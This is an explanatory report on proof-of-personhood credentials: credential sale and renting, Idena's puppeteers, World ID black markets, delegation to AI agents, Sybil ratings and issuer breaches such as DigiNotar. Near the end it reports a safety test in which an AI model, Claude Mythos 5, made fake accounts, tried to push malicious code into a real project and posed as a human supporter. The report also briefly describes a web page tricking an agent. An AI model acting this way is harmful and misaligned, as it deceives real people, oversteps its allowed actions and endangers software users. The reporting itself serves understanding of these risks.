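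Stricter identity checks raise the price of an account, but accounts that have passed them are still sold. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language shop that sells TikTok accounts in bulk, including some labelled as having passed real-name registration, which in China involves a national identity check. The label could be false, the seller could have used stolen documents, or real people could have registered and sold their accounts. In the last two cases, a platform that relies on the registration will see the same valid result. A better face match could stop only the use of stolen documents.

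## What happens when real people sell or lend their credentials?

When a person registers an account honestly and then sells it, there is no forgery to detect. Suppose Ruth gets her forum badge in the usual way, then hands her phone to a marketing firm for $30. Her passport is genuine, the bank checked the right face, and the phone holds the key that the wallet company signed. Every attestation in the chain is true, but Omar is wrong to conclude that Ruth writes the posts.

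A stricter check will stop more forgers, but it won't stop a real person who willingly sells or lends their credentials, as in the Maryland hiring case. If the bank's check passes 99% of the people who will keep their badges, it also passes 99% of those who will sell them, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help distinguish the two groups.

If Ruth sells the badge outright, someone else uses it from then on. Renting it out lets her come back whenever an issuer wants to see a live human, and the only false claim is that she is acting for herself. Idena, the network that tested all its members at the same time, made selling difficult and ended up with a lot of renting.

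### Puzzles and locked stakes

Idena opened in August 2019 with the aim of giving each person one account, one vote and one share of the network's rewards. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes what happened up to May 2022. The account is not flattering, although Nikulin is a founder of Idena and both Nikulin and Berman hold Idena's currency.

At a time announced in advance, every member had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle was a set of photographs, put together by another member, that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. Based on anecdotes, Ohlhaver and colleagues think a few people managed to keep two accounts, and very few kept three, even though everyone was tested at once. They report that no bots got in during this period. Sessions took place every one to three weeks, and people who kept missing or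 failing them lost their accounts.

Idena also tried to prevent sales by locking 20% of everything an account earned. Withdrawing this stake closed the account. Suppose Omar sells an account with $50 locked in it. He can keep a copy of the private key and withdraw the $50 as soon as the buyer has paid, which leaves the buyer with nothing. A sensible buyer won't take that risk, which increases as the account ages and its stake grows. The buyer would also need somebody to solve the puzzles at the next session.

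### The puppeteers

An operator could avoid both problems by paying people to attend every session and keeping the keys. Ohlhaver and colleagues call these operators puppeteers and the people they pay puppets. Some puppets used a modified version of Idena's software that hid the key from them, while others could see the key but didn't know what it was for. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about finding more than 500 people who would take the test, or find others to take it, for payment in local currency.

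That month Idena began putting watermarks on its puzzle pages to warn puppets, but the warnings had little effect. Some puppets may have been unable to read them or may not have cared, and an operator could easily replace anyone who left.

In March 2021 Idena tried to bring the pools into the open. Until then, every account had needed its own continuously running software to earn full rewards. Now members could delegate their accounts to a pool, whose operator ran the software once for all of them. In exchange, each pool had only one vote. The change made pools visible, but it also made them cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61%, while independent accounts fell from 62% to 27%. In May 2022 accounts and rewards were distributed as follows:

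| Who controlled the accounts | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The 23 operators of the largest pools | At least 40% | About 48% |
| The three biggest of those operators | About 19% | About 24% |
| Independent members | About 27% | About 18% |

The 23 operators made up less than 0.6% of the separate parties in the network.

### How certain is the 40%?

Ohlhaver and colleagues manually examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. In every pool, different accounts had joined or closed at the same moment or one right after another, which suggests a single party was signing for all of them. Money also flowed from the accounts to the operators. With minor exceptions, this included rewards members had earned before joining, when the operator had done nothing for them yet. Transfers between pools showed that some had the same owner, so the 31 pools belonged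 to 23 operators.

This is strong evidence that the operators held the members' keys, but weaker evidence that the members were puppets. A group of friends who trusted one person with all their keys could leave the same records. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that if so many people had willingly hired someone to manage their keys, there would have been advertisements and customer complaints, and they knew of none. This is plausible, though a customer in Indonesia might not have complained where Idena's founders would see it.

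Two operators, with about 14% of all accounts between them, confirmed that they paid people to take the test. The other 26 percentage points are inferred. At least one pool was probably mixed. Its Egyptian operator returned money to some accounts but also shared a video of children taking part. It is unclear whether the children were paid or thought they were playing a game.

The share of accounts whose keys somebody else held could also be higher than 40%. The study did not check 84 medium-sized pools, which held another 21.5% of the network, and a puppeteer could have run accounts that never joined a pool. Whether the members understood the arrangement matters less for a site that counts votes, because whoever has the key can cast the vote.

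### What a World ID sells for

Idena's operators had to pay people for every session, but World scans a person's irises only once, so in the simplest trade the buyer pays only once.

In May 2023 the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that people in China, where World did not operate, were buying credentials from abroad. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) puts the lowest price at $30. No BS Bitcoin's *Black Market for Worldcoin Credentials Pops Up in China*, which summarises reporting by CoinDesk, puts it at $20 and mentions listings on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. Many of the credentials came from Cambodia and Kenya.

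Early reports described a trade in iris scans, but World said people were selling verified World IDs instead, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder’s Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data*. The sellers had verified at an Orb and let the credential go to someone else's app. World reported "a few hundred instances". About 1.7 million people had enrolled by then, so 300 sales would be roughly 0.02% of enrollments, but World could count only the sales it had noticed.

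The company changed the sign-up procedure and replaced fixed QR codes with ones that keep changing. This probably made it harder to enrol with a screenshot of a distant buyer's code, but it wouldn't stop an agent who brings a phone to the Orb. World conceded that its precautions did not fully protect against collusion.

In Singapore the following year, agents did turn up in person. Reporters found migrant workers queueing for scans in a shopping mall basement, many apparently following instructions from agents with no obvious connection to World. One worker said each of them got about $45 in cash, presumably Singapore dollars (about US$34), for handing over the new account and its tokens, according to The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024). In August 2024 the police arrested five people and seized more than 200 mobile phones,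 according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement* (2024). By September they were investigating seven people.

The suspected offence was providing payment services without a licence, not deceiving the sites that rely on World IDs. The police also warned that people who give away or sell their accounts will be liable if someone uses those accounts for crime. The warning might deter a seller who understands what the account is for, but probably not one who thinks only of getting $45 for a few minutes in a queue.

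These prices don't show what the credential alone is worth, because the buyer also got the cryptocurrency that World gives new members. A buyer who expected $60 in tokens would pay $45 for an account even if the credential were useless. ZachXBT, who investigates cryptocurrency projects, argues that the black market has undermined World's original aim of proving that users are human, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*. The size of that effect is hard to judge, because nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of how many World IDs have changed hands.

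### The price of the thousandth credential

No system can rule out sales altogether, so it is more useful to ask how much a credential costs to buy. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* describes an ideal in which a person's first credential is free and every further one is infinitely expensive. In practice, an attacker will keep buying credentials as long as the next one is worth more than it costs.

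Ohlhaver and colleagues report that an Idena account typically earned between $2 and $14 per session. Nobody knows what puppeteers actually paid the people behind the accounts, but two rough estimates are possible. A puppeteer who passed on the whole reward would pay that $2 to $14. One who paid the median Indonesian wage, which the study estimates at $0.72 an hour, would pay $0.36 for half an hour's work. Both estimates assume that recruitment is free, nobody gets caught, and the thousandth person asks for no more than the first.

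| Credentials the operator controls | Price of the last one | Total for all but the operator's own | Total at the Indonesian wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2–14 | $2–14 | $0.36 |
| 10 | $2–14 | $18–126 | $3.24 |
| 1,000 | $2–14 | $1,998–13,986 | About $360 |

These totals cover one session, and the operator has to pay again for the next. The thousandth credential costs no more than the second, but under the rule Buterin prefers, in which *N* identities take *N*² units of effort, the thousandth alone would take 1,999 times as much effort as the first.

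The operator also collects the rewards, so Idena's basic income funds the attack on the network. At the Indonesian wage, each puppet costs $0.36 and brings in at least $2, leaving the operator at least $1.64 per extra credential before other expenses.

A forum that pays its members nothing avoids this problem, but other sites can expose it to the same problem. Every new site that accepts a credential gives buyers another use for it, while the price stays the same. Suppose credentials cost $30 and the forum holds a poll that one side is winning by 500 votes. Buying 501 votes would cost $15,030, which may be more than the result is worth to anyone. But if an online shop then starts giving $40 to each verified human, buyers will buy credentials to claim the $40 and can also use them in the poll at no extra cost.

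A quota for each person, as in Porcelli's design, limits how much one seller can offer but not how many people will sell.

### Making a purchase risky

Ohlhaver and colleagues believe that stakes discouraged the sale of Idena accounts, but operators turned to renting them instead. The stakes also burdened honest members, who couldn't spend a fifth of their earnings without giving up their accounts and lost that money if they missed too many sessions. A stake works only if the seller can withdraw it, which a puppet who has never seen the key can't do. After March 2021, pool operators could also withdraw the stakes of delegated accounts, even without the members' keys.

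Another way to make buyers nervous is to let sellers take their accounts back. In March 2023 World described a plan to let people recover their World IDs by visiting an Orb again and having their irises matched. As far as Ohlhaver and colleagues knew, the feature was still not available that December.

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* works out what such a rule could add to the price of a false entry in Proof of Humanity, where applicants put down a deposit. Suppose that the attacker pays the deposit and that a seller who reclaims the entry gets to keep it. If a share *r* of sellers do so, the attacker needs 1/(1 − *r*) entries for each one that lasts, and the price of a lasting entry rises by:

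(1/(1 − *r*) − 1) × deposit

With a $150 deposit, the increase is $37.50 if a fifth of sellers reclaim their entries, $150 if half do, and $1,350 if nine in ten do. The true increase is slightly larger, because the attacker has also paid the sellers who reclaimed their entries.

Reclaiming an account won't have much effect unless it is easy, but an easy procedure also helps thieves. Someone who could fool an Orb with a copy of Ruth's iris might take over her account. Many sellers would never use the procedure, because they don't know about it, have no internet access, are afraid of the agent or want to be paid again next month. Reclaiming also comes too late if the buyer needed the account for only one vote.

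### Asking the person to come back

A site can check that the person using a credential is the one who enrolled. World's white paper proposed doing this by comparing faces on the user's own phone. Value The Markets' *World ID Upgrade Strengthens Biometric Identity Verification for Consumers and AI Agents* describes a newer feature, "human continuity", which verifies that the same person is present across several sessions. Singal reports that World's tools for banks also combine its credentials with liveness checks.

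Face checks can stop an outright sale, because the buyer's face won't match. A buyer can still pay the owner to appear for each check, as Idena's operators did, but this means paying a wage instead of a single price. At $2 every two weeks, a credential that once sold for $30 would cost $52 a year. More frequent checks raise the price, but they also interrupt honest users more often and shut out people without a working camera. Face checks also rely on the user's phone, and World's white paper acknowledged that nobody can be sure the phone is running the right software or sending a real camera image.

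*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests a live video interview in which a member of the community asks applicants whether anyone is paying them. This would probably catch people who don't know what they are signing up for, but it would not catch someone the buyer has coached or is threatening from behind the camera.

In-person events don't need cameras or documents. *Coercion-Resistant E-voting and Proof of Personhood* (Merino and Ford, 2025) describes "pseudonym parties", which Ford and Strauss proposed in 2008. People gather in a hall, the doors close at a set time, and each person gets one token on the way out. If every hall closes at the same moment, nobody can collect two tokens. The organisers don't need to know anyone's name, but people have to reach a hall at a fixed time, which is hard for many carers, shift workers and disabled people. The event by itself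 doesn't prevent people from renting out their tokens, because a buyer can wait outside.

### Credentials that a buyer can't trust

Merino and Ford's answer to the buyer outside is a system called TRIP, which gives people fake credentials along with their real one. It was designed for voting and works as follows:

1. Ruth gets a ticket that she can use once and takes it into a private booth.
2. A machine in the booth prints her real credential on paper, and then one or more fakes.
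3. The sequence in which the machine prints the codes on each paper shows Ruth which credential is real, but she can't prove it to anybody afterwards.
4. Both kinds appear to work when she votes. Before the count, a program shuffles the encrypted ballots and discards those cast with fakes, without revealing who cast them.

Ruth can now sell a fake and vote with the real credential. A buyer who expects half of all sellers to do this should cut a $30 offer to $15. In a study of a prototype, 96% of participants understood what the fake credentials were for, 76% created at least one, and 53% said they would create one in real life.

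Honest users have to visit the booth and remember which paper holds the real credential. If Ruth mixes them up, her vote won't count and she won't be told. Someone under pressure from a buyer or a relative also has to trust the machine not to reveal which credential is real.

Fake credentials also work only if the buyer can't tell they're fake. A secret ballot hides whether a particular vote counted, but a buyer on Ruth's forum would soon notice if posts made with a credential never appeared. And a puppet who doesn't know what the credential is for has no reason to keep the real one.

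### Keys locked in hardware

Vote buyers can also use technology to make sure sellers keep their word. Some computer chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, where even the chip's owner can't alter the program that is running. Ruth could keep her voting key there, controlled by a program that signs only the ballots a buyer chooses. The buyer can check remotely which program is running, so they don't have to trust Ruth.

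In 2018 Daian, Kell and colleagues warned that buyers could combine many such votes in a hidden pool, which they called a "Dark DAO". A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that uses software to enforce its rules. Outsiders would see only ordinary votes, and even the sellers might not know how the pool had used theirs. Locked keys could also defeat a stake like Idena's, because the program could block the withdrawal that buyers worry about.

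The proposed defence is a proof of "complete knowledge", which shows that the holder can use a key for any purpose. If Ruth has given this proof, she can always vote against the buyer's wishes, so her promise to obey is worth much less to the buyer. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, some researchers argue that only more trusted hardware can provide this assurance. Honest voters might then need a suitable device and have to trust its manufacturer.

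The proof shows someone has full use of the key, but not that they are the right person. Idena's puppeteers had full use of thousands of keys, so they could have given the proof for every one. Ohlhaver and colleagues also warn that blocking electronic vote-buying may encourage buyers to pay in cash instead.

### One vote for each pool

Idena kept puppeteers from taking over its votes by counting each pool as one voter. In May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of all accounts but only about 2.4% of the votes. Independent members held about 89% of the votes and used this majority to change the network's rules so that puppeteering paid less.

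This worked because the operators cared more about money than votes. They gave up their extra votes by revealing their pools, but saved on running costs. An operator who wanted to win a vote could have taken the accounts out of the pool and waited three sessions for each to regain its own vote, though Ohlhaver and colleagues saw nobody do this. The rule also penalized families and friends who had pooled their accounts by choice, since they too had to share a single vote.

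## What does a human's vouch say about an AI agent?

Idena's operators hired real people to stand behind accounts. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, allow the reverse, in which a real person registers an account and software uses it. Suppose Ruth's agent answers posts on the forum while she is at work. Omar might take her badge to support any of four statements:

1. *Presence.* A human is typing.
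2. *Authorisation.* A human allowed this agent to do this.
3. *Answerability.* A human will face the consequences if the agent does harm.
4. *Limit.* This agent is one of a limited number per human.

Presence is false here even if the other three are true, and presence is what Omar will probably assume.

The limit matters because agents are so easy to create. Snow (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that 1.6 million agents registered within days on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Nobody could reliably say how many people were behind them, or which posts came from humans pretending to be bots.

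No common standard covers these statements yet. *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (2026), a draft proposal from the company Helixar, says there is no standard way to record who authorised an agent, for what, and through which intermediaries. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, also includes agent identity standards among the gaps it identifies.

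### Authenticated delegation, step by step

The simplest way for Ruth to delegate is to let the agent log in as her. The site then can't tell the agent from Ruth, so it can't give the agent fewer powers than she has. *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's credentials. The portal gives the agent every record, including a specialist's video that it can't process. The doctor then gets a recommendation based on part of the evidence, with no warning that anything is missing.

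South and colleagues propose *authenticated delegation*, which lets a site verify that its visitor is an AI agent, whom the agent is acting for and what that person has allowed. The design extends OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, two protocols that websites already use for shared logins and for permissions such as letting an app read a calendar. If Ruth wants her agent to book a flight, it would work roughly as follows:

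1. *User credential.* Ruth logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token about her.
2. *Agent credential.* She registers the agent with the same provider. A second token identifies this particular agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The company that supplies the agent could do this step automatically.
3. *Delegation token.* Ruth issues a signed statement that connects the two and sets the scope and expiry, such as "one ticket to Lisbon, up to $400, until Friday".
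4. *Check.* The agent presents the tokens to the airline. The airline verifies them with the provider and compares the order with the scope.

The airline can now enforce Ruth's limits even if the agent doesn't. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into ordering ten tickets, the airline will refuse the order. South and colleagues suggest that people write an agent's permissions in ordinary language, have a model translate them into fixed rules, and approve the rules. They acknowledge that the translation may be wrong, and that relying on a few large identity providers could concentrate private data and power.

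Fixed rules work well for prices and dates, but less well for conversation. "May post on the forum" is a valid scope, but Omar can't tell from it whether Ruth agrees with anything the agent posts.

An agent may also pass part of its job to another agent. The Decentralized Identity Foundation lists seven things people can do when sharing access in the physical world that online systems don't fully support. They include passing on only part of a permission, passing on a permission that someone else granted, taking a permission back, and naming a responsible party. If Ruth's agent uses a second agent to pay for the ticket, it should be able to pass on permission to spend up to $400 without giving access to her email.

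Naming a responsible party is easier than holding that party responsible. Under American agency law, people can be bound by what a representative does if an outsider would reasonably think they had authorised it. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how this doctrine will apply to AI agents. They cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's service. A delegation token would make such disputes easier to settle by showing what Ruth had authorised, but the airline would still need to find her and make her pay.

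### One hat per human

AgentKit, which World launched in March 2026, lets a site identify which agents belong to the same human, but gives it almost no information about that person or the task they delegated.

Ruth needs a World ID from an Orb and a wallet for her agent, which is a key pair that can also make payments. She approves the wallet's address in World's app, and a public registry called AgentBook records the address beside an anonymous number that stands for her. The agent never receives the World ID itself. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, the documentation of a search service for AI programs, a site then makes three checks:

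1. It sends the agent a challenge and verifies that the registered wallet signed the reply.
2. It looks up the wallet in AgentBook and finds the anonymous number.
3. It checks how much that human's agents have already used.

Exa gives each human 100 free searches a month. Ruth can register a thousand agents, but they will share those 100 searches. A limit per agent would give her 100,000. AgentKit therefore restricts what a site gives her agents in total, but not how many she has.

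Sharing a registry seems to reduce privacy. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* describes another service, which supplies web browsers for agents and looks up wallets in the same registry. If Exa and Browserbase find the same number for Ruth, they can tell that they are serving the same person, even if she uses a different agent for each. The nullifiers described earlier prevent this by giving each site a different number for the same person.

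World demonstrated AgentKit by offering 500 "Human in the Loop" hats, one per verified human. The news site Unchained reports that buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom claimed all of them, and that creating extra agents did not get anyone extra hats. *I Bought a $100 Hat for $0*, by bykamo, a developer in Kyoto, describes how the shop gave a 100% discount to agents with a human behind them, once per World ID. The discount code ended in the same characters as bykamo's nullifier, which suggests that the system calculates the code from the nullifier and would give the same code to any other agent of the same person.

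The plug-in meant to let bykamo's agent shop didn't load properly, so bykamo ran the plug-in's scripts by hand and still got the hat. The shop checked a key, and the check worked the same whether a program or a person was using the key.

The sale is good evidence that a cap per credential works, but weaker evidence that 500 different people wanted a hat. The $100 list price was well above the lowest black-market prices for a World ID, so a reseller could have paid people to register wallets and kept the difference. Nobody has reported this, and 500 hats may have been too small a prize to attract an organised buyer.

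None of the schemes described so far supports all four statements:

| What the site checks | Presence | Authorisation | Answerability | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's ordinary login | Often assumed, not shown | Not shown | Only if the site knows who she is | Only if the site limits accounts |
| Authenticated delegation | No, the visitor is openly an agent | Yes, for a stated task | Yes, if the provider can identify her | Only if the provider limits accounts |
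| AgentKit | No | Yes, for the agent but not for each task | Weak: a site can block her but not name her | Yes, on what her agents receive in total |
| A live face check | Yes, at the moment of the check | No | No | Only with a record of who enrolled |

World makes a modest claim about the badge. Tiago Sada, chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, said it shows "a real and a unique human" and that sites can still block users they suspect of bad faith, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman-Backed Startup Aims to Verify Humans Behind AI Transactions*.

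### Delegated, rented or stolen?

A site that checks a registered wallet receives the same valid signature in each of these cases:

- Ruth's agent is running an errand for her.
- A marketing firm paid Ruth to approve a wallet that the firm controls.
- A thief copied the key from Ruth's computer.
- Ruth is typing the commands herself.

Authenticated delegation helps a little against theft, because a thief who steals a token for one flight to Lisbon can't use it for anything else. But limiting a token's scope doesn't prevent renting, since Ruth can sign whatever scope the marketing firm asks for.

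To tell the cases apart, the site would have to identify Ruth, monitor her behaviour or ask for her face. That would take away her privacy and defeat the purpose of an agent that works while she is busy. Some designers accept the ambiguity and limit the quantity instead, as Porcelli does with tokens. Belshaw, in *Securing Verifiable Credentials for a world of agentic AI*, makes a similar argument for PACT credentials, which lose one use each time the holder presents them. Belshaw compares this layer to a turnstile and suggests adding it to ordinary credentials, so that a site can ask for both a badge and proof that the visitor is acting at human scale.

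This is a reasonable choice for rationing. If Ruth's brother uses her credential to get a hat, she can't get one herself, and the shop has still given away only one hat per credential. ETHGlobal's *Proof-of-Human* (2026), a prize-winning project from a programming contest, applies the same idea to a raffle for scarce goods. Each verified human gets one entry, whether they enter through a website or an agent. The random draw also removes the advantage that agents would get from their speed if there were only a cap.

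The turnstile doesn't stop renting, and it has no bearing on whether the credential's owner is there.

### When presence matters

On a dating site, people want to know whether their match is reading their messages. Suppose Omar's match has a valid credential, has authorised an agent to chat, accepts responsibility for what it writes, and runs only one agent. Every statement that AgentKit or a delegation token could support is then true, even though Omar is chatting with software and his match may not be reading his messages.

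Meetings have the same problem. A colleague's agent may be welcome to take notes, but people who need to discuss a decision with the colleague need that person to hear them and respond.

Voting is less clear-cut. If Ruth decides how to vote and her agent submits the ballot, the count is right and the choice is hers. If she leaves the choice to the agent, she still casts only one vote, but it may no longer express her opinion. And if ten thousand people leave the choice to the same model, the poll will record ten thousand opinions that come largely from one source.

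South and colleagues argue that human-only spaces could admit declared agents with a verified person behind them. This helps honest users, but an agent credential can only prove that a visitor is an agent, and not having one doesn't prove that the visitor is human. Someone passing off an agent as a person can leave out the credential and use an ordinary login. People will declare their agents when they gain something by it, such as free searches or a hat, but on a dating site they have an incentive to hide them.

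Snow reports that OpenAI has considered a social network without bots, perhaps using World's Orb or Apple's Face ID to check users. A face check would show that a person was present at login. To show that this person also wrote the posts, the network would have to watch them write, and even then they could be copying from another screen.

### Ratings for agents

A site that can't learn much from an agent's owner might ask the agent's previous customers. ERC-8004, a protocol that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, provides a public registry of agents and another of their ratings. An agent's registered owner or operator can't rate it, but anyone else can, even without having used it. An owner can get around this restriction by rating the agent from a new wallet.

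Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Most of the ratings were on one called Base. Reviewers there could attach a proof of payment or a link to a completed task, but few did:

| Evidence attached (Base) | Ratings | Flagged as Sybil | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed payment proof | 770 | 713 | 92.6% |
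| Link to a task | 43 | 43 | 100% |
| None | 121,970 | 112,921 | 92.6% |

If the flags are right, a payment claim doesn't help distinguish Sybil ratings from the rest. About 0.63% of the ratings in each group carry one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. A receipt ought to be good evidence of a real customer, but the protocol doesn't check these claims, and a reviewer can enter anything.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by tracing money. A new wallet needs a small amount of currency to pay transaction fees, so they looked up who first sent funds to each reviewer's wallet, and then who first funded those senders. When several reviewers led back to the same source, they treated those reviewers as one coordinated group. A shared source is a sensible clue because somebody who creates a hundred wallets has to fund them all, and the easiest way is from one place.

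It is only a clue, though, because a currency exchange might send first funds to thousands of customers who have never met. The study excludes funders that are automated contracts, but an exchange can also pay from an ordinary wallet. Xiong and colleagues don't include false positives of this kind in their list of limitations. The method can also miss coordinated reviewers, such as those whose operator funds each wallet separately. The researchers traced one of the excluded contracts to its operator and found 80 wallets that had each given a score of 100 to ten agents. All but one of these wallets then became inactive.

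The 713 flagged payment claims call for caution because most of the 770 claims seem to refer to real transactions. In an appendix, Xiong and colleagues report that 669 ratings on Base cite an identifier that matches a real payment. All but one of those payments went to the same escrow service, which holds a customer's money until a job is finished. Some operators may have paid for jobs so that they could leave ratings, or the flagged group may include genuine customers whose wallets had a common funder. Because the money goes into a shared account, the payment record doesn't show which agent earned it.

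Other results don't depend on the flags. About 94% of the reviewers on Base had never sent the kind of payment the study looked for, so they can't have paid that way for the agents they rated. Submitting a rating there typically cost $0.0027, and one extra top score could lift the typical agent's average to 90 out of 100. Even if the method wrongly flagged many honest reviewers, a high score would still be very weak evidence of satisfied customers.

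Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a real interaction and limiting influence per person or funder instead of per wallet. A registry like AgentBook could help enforce the limit. If Ruth had a thousand agents, they would together have only as much influence as one reviewer, although she could still give her own agent a good review.

### An agent that made its own supporter

The fake reviewers on Base presumably had human operators who wanted better ratings, but in July 2026 an AI model invented a supporter without anyone asking it to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had run hacking challenges 122 times with several models. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off cyber safeguards, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In ten runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned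 actions by agents against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It then opened a second account, posed as another human and endorsed the code, according to a passage of AISI's report that Willison quotes. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours. When a maintainer objected, the model replied, "I don't think your warning is fair", according to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). The maintainer refused the code, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. It is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

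The tactic resembles the pressure that "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" put on Lasse Collin, but this time no person had to write the supporter's messages. An agent that can open two accounts can probably open twenty, so a project that counts accounts may count the same agent many times.

Counting only one endorsement per personhood credential would have helped here, as it would have with XZ, but it wouldn't have helped against an operator who had rented twenty credentials. The maintainer's refusal would have stopped the code however many accounts had praised it.

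## What happens when an issuer is breached or a vouch must be withdrawn?

Renting and delegation misuse credentials that an issuer was right to grant. If somebody takes over the issuer, its signature no longer shows that anyone made a check, which affects every relying party further along the chain. The best-documented case involves websites. When a browser opens google.com, the site sends a certificate, which is an issuer's signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that name. The browser accepts the certificate if the signature traces back to an issuer on its built-in list. In 2011 that list included DigiNotar, a Dutch company set up by notaries.

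### Fifty days at DigiNotar

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the DigiNotar breach for the Dutch government. An intruder got into the company's public web servers, worked inwards, and eventually controlled all eight servers that issued certificates. A separate hardware module held the signing keys, but it would sign requests from those servers whenever a key was active, so the intruder could use the keys without copying them.

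| Date in 2011 | What happened | Days after the false Google certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder enters the outer servers | – |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificates, including one for Google | 0 |
| 19 July | DigiNotar discovers false certificates and starts revoking them | 9 |
| 4 August | Use of the Google certificate rises quickly | 25 |
| 28 August | A Gmail user reports a browser warning | 49 |
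| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate | 50 |
| 3 September | The Dutch government and most browser makers stop trusting DigiNotar | 55 |

DigiNotar's staff made the July discovery after repairing a routine test that compared issued certificates with the company's records. They revoked 332 certificates that month (Prins, 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*) and thought they had contained the breach. Investigators eventually identified 531. One that the staff had missed covered every google.com address. It had no entry in the issuing system's records, so DigiNotar did not know to revoke it. The company's status service, which browsers could use to check any certificate, normally returned "good" for serial numbers it didn't recognise.

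Chrome made an extra check on Google's own certificates, and its warning exposed the certificate. By then somebody had spent weeks posing as Google to intercept people's traffic. The status service had logged queries about the certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. This is a very rough count of victims, because many people can share one address and some older browsers never sent queries.

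On 1 September DigiNotar reversed the service's rule so that it returned "revoked" for every serial number missing from the company's records. But the intruder had tampered with the logs, which sat on the same servers, and might have issued false certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones. Since nobody could reliably tell them apart, the remedy was to distrust the whole company. A court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

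Honest customers lost their certificates too, and replacing them took time. Revoking the certificates for government services took until 28 September. According to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, the tax administration kept some of its certificates, with extra safeguards, even after the final round in November.

### One leaked key, many phones

A wallet company needs to know that the key behind Ruth's credential is locked inside her phone. Android phones can show this with an attestation, signed by a key the manufacturer installs at the factory. Many phones share each of these factory keys, because apps could use a unique key to track a phone's owner. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that some manufacturers failed to protect these keys. With a copy of one, a modified phone can pass as an untouched one, which weakens any check that relies on the phone, such as a face match.

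Google can revoke a leaked key, but this cuts off every phone that shares it. If 100,000 phones share a key and 50 people have copied it, revoking it cuts off 2,000 legitimate phones for each dishonest user. A-SIT Plus says Google estimates this damage before revoking a key. Community reports suggest that black-market keys often last between a few days and two weeks once many people use them. The reports probably understate how long leaked keys usually last, since a buyer who uses a key sparingly may never attract attention.

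Google has made two changes that help. Barnes and Willden (2019), in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, announced a single public list of bad keys to replace a less flexible system. The list gives the reason for each entry and distinguishes keys that Google has revoked permanently from those it has suspended. Newer phones fetch short-lived certificates over the internet instead of relying for years on a key from the factory, and Android 15 requires this.

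### Stolen logins and paid enrolments at World

The operators who run World's Orbs help enrol its users, and in May 2023 TechCrunch reported that malware had stolen some of their passwords. According to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin nears $100M funding round amid security concerns*, TechCrunch's sources had seen the logins of at least seven operators for sale or in circulation over the previous six months. The operators' accounts didn't require a second login step, such as a code from a phone. Gizmodo reports that the intruders could see a portal with operators' earnings and sign-ups.

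The company said the operators had no access to users' personal data and that none of that data had leaked. No report shows that anyone used the passwords to create a false World ID. A second login step would make a stolen password much less useful, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest operator.

In a later scheme in Berlin, which needed no stolen passwords, scammers paid refugees, homeless people and people with addictions to have their irises scanned and hand over the free cryptocurrency, according to Morse in *Grifters reportedly scammed Worldcoin out of almost $700,000 in crypto*. New members got ten tokens each, worth a little over $110 at the peak in March 2024. If the scammers took only those tokens, $700,000 would mean roughly 6,000 enrolments at that price, and more at a lower one. The Orb would have correctly identified each person as new. Revoking all those credentials would mostly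 have punished the people the scammers had used.

Another company, Humanity Protocol, which scans palms, lost control of important private keys in June 2026 after malware infected a developer's computer. The computer held backups of seven keys, made by mistake around the network's launch a year earlier. Biometric Update's *Humanity Protocol key storage error, malware infection lead to massive token breach* reported no sign that the palm scans had failed. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Humanity Protocol loses $36 million to employee laptop compromise*, the attacker took or created 447 million tokens, and the company lost about $36 million.

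The network's contracts required several signatures so that one stolen key would not be enough. The Defiant reports that any three of six keys could take over a bridge between two blockchains, and that the laptop held at least three. If one person can reach three keys at once, three signatures are not good evidence that three people agreed. Investigators had not established when the attacker first got in, and the attacker still controlled one token contract after the company published its account.

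### Five ways to withdraw a credential

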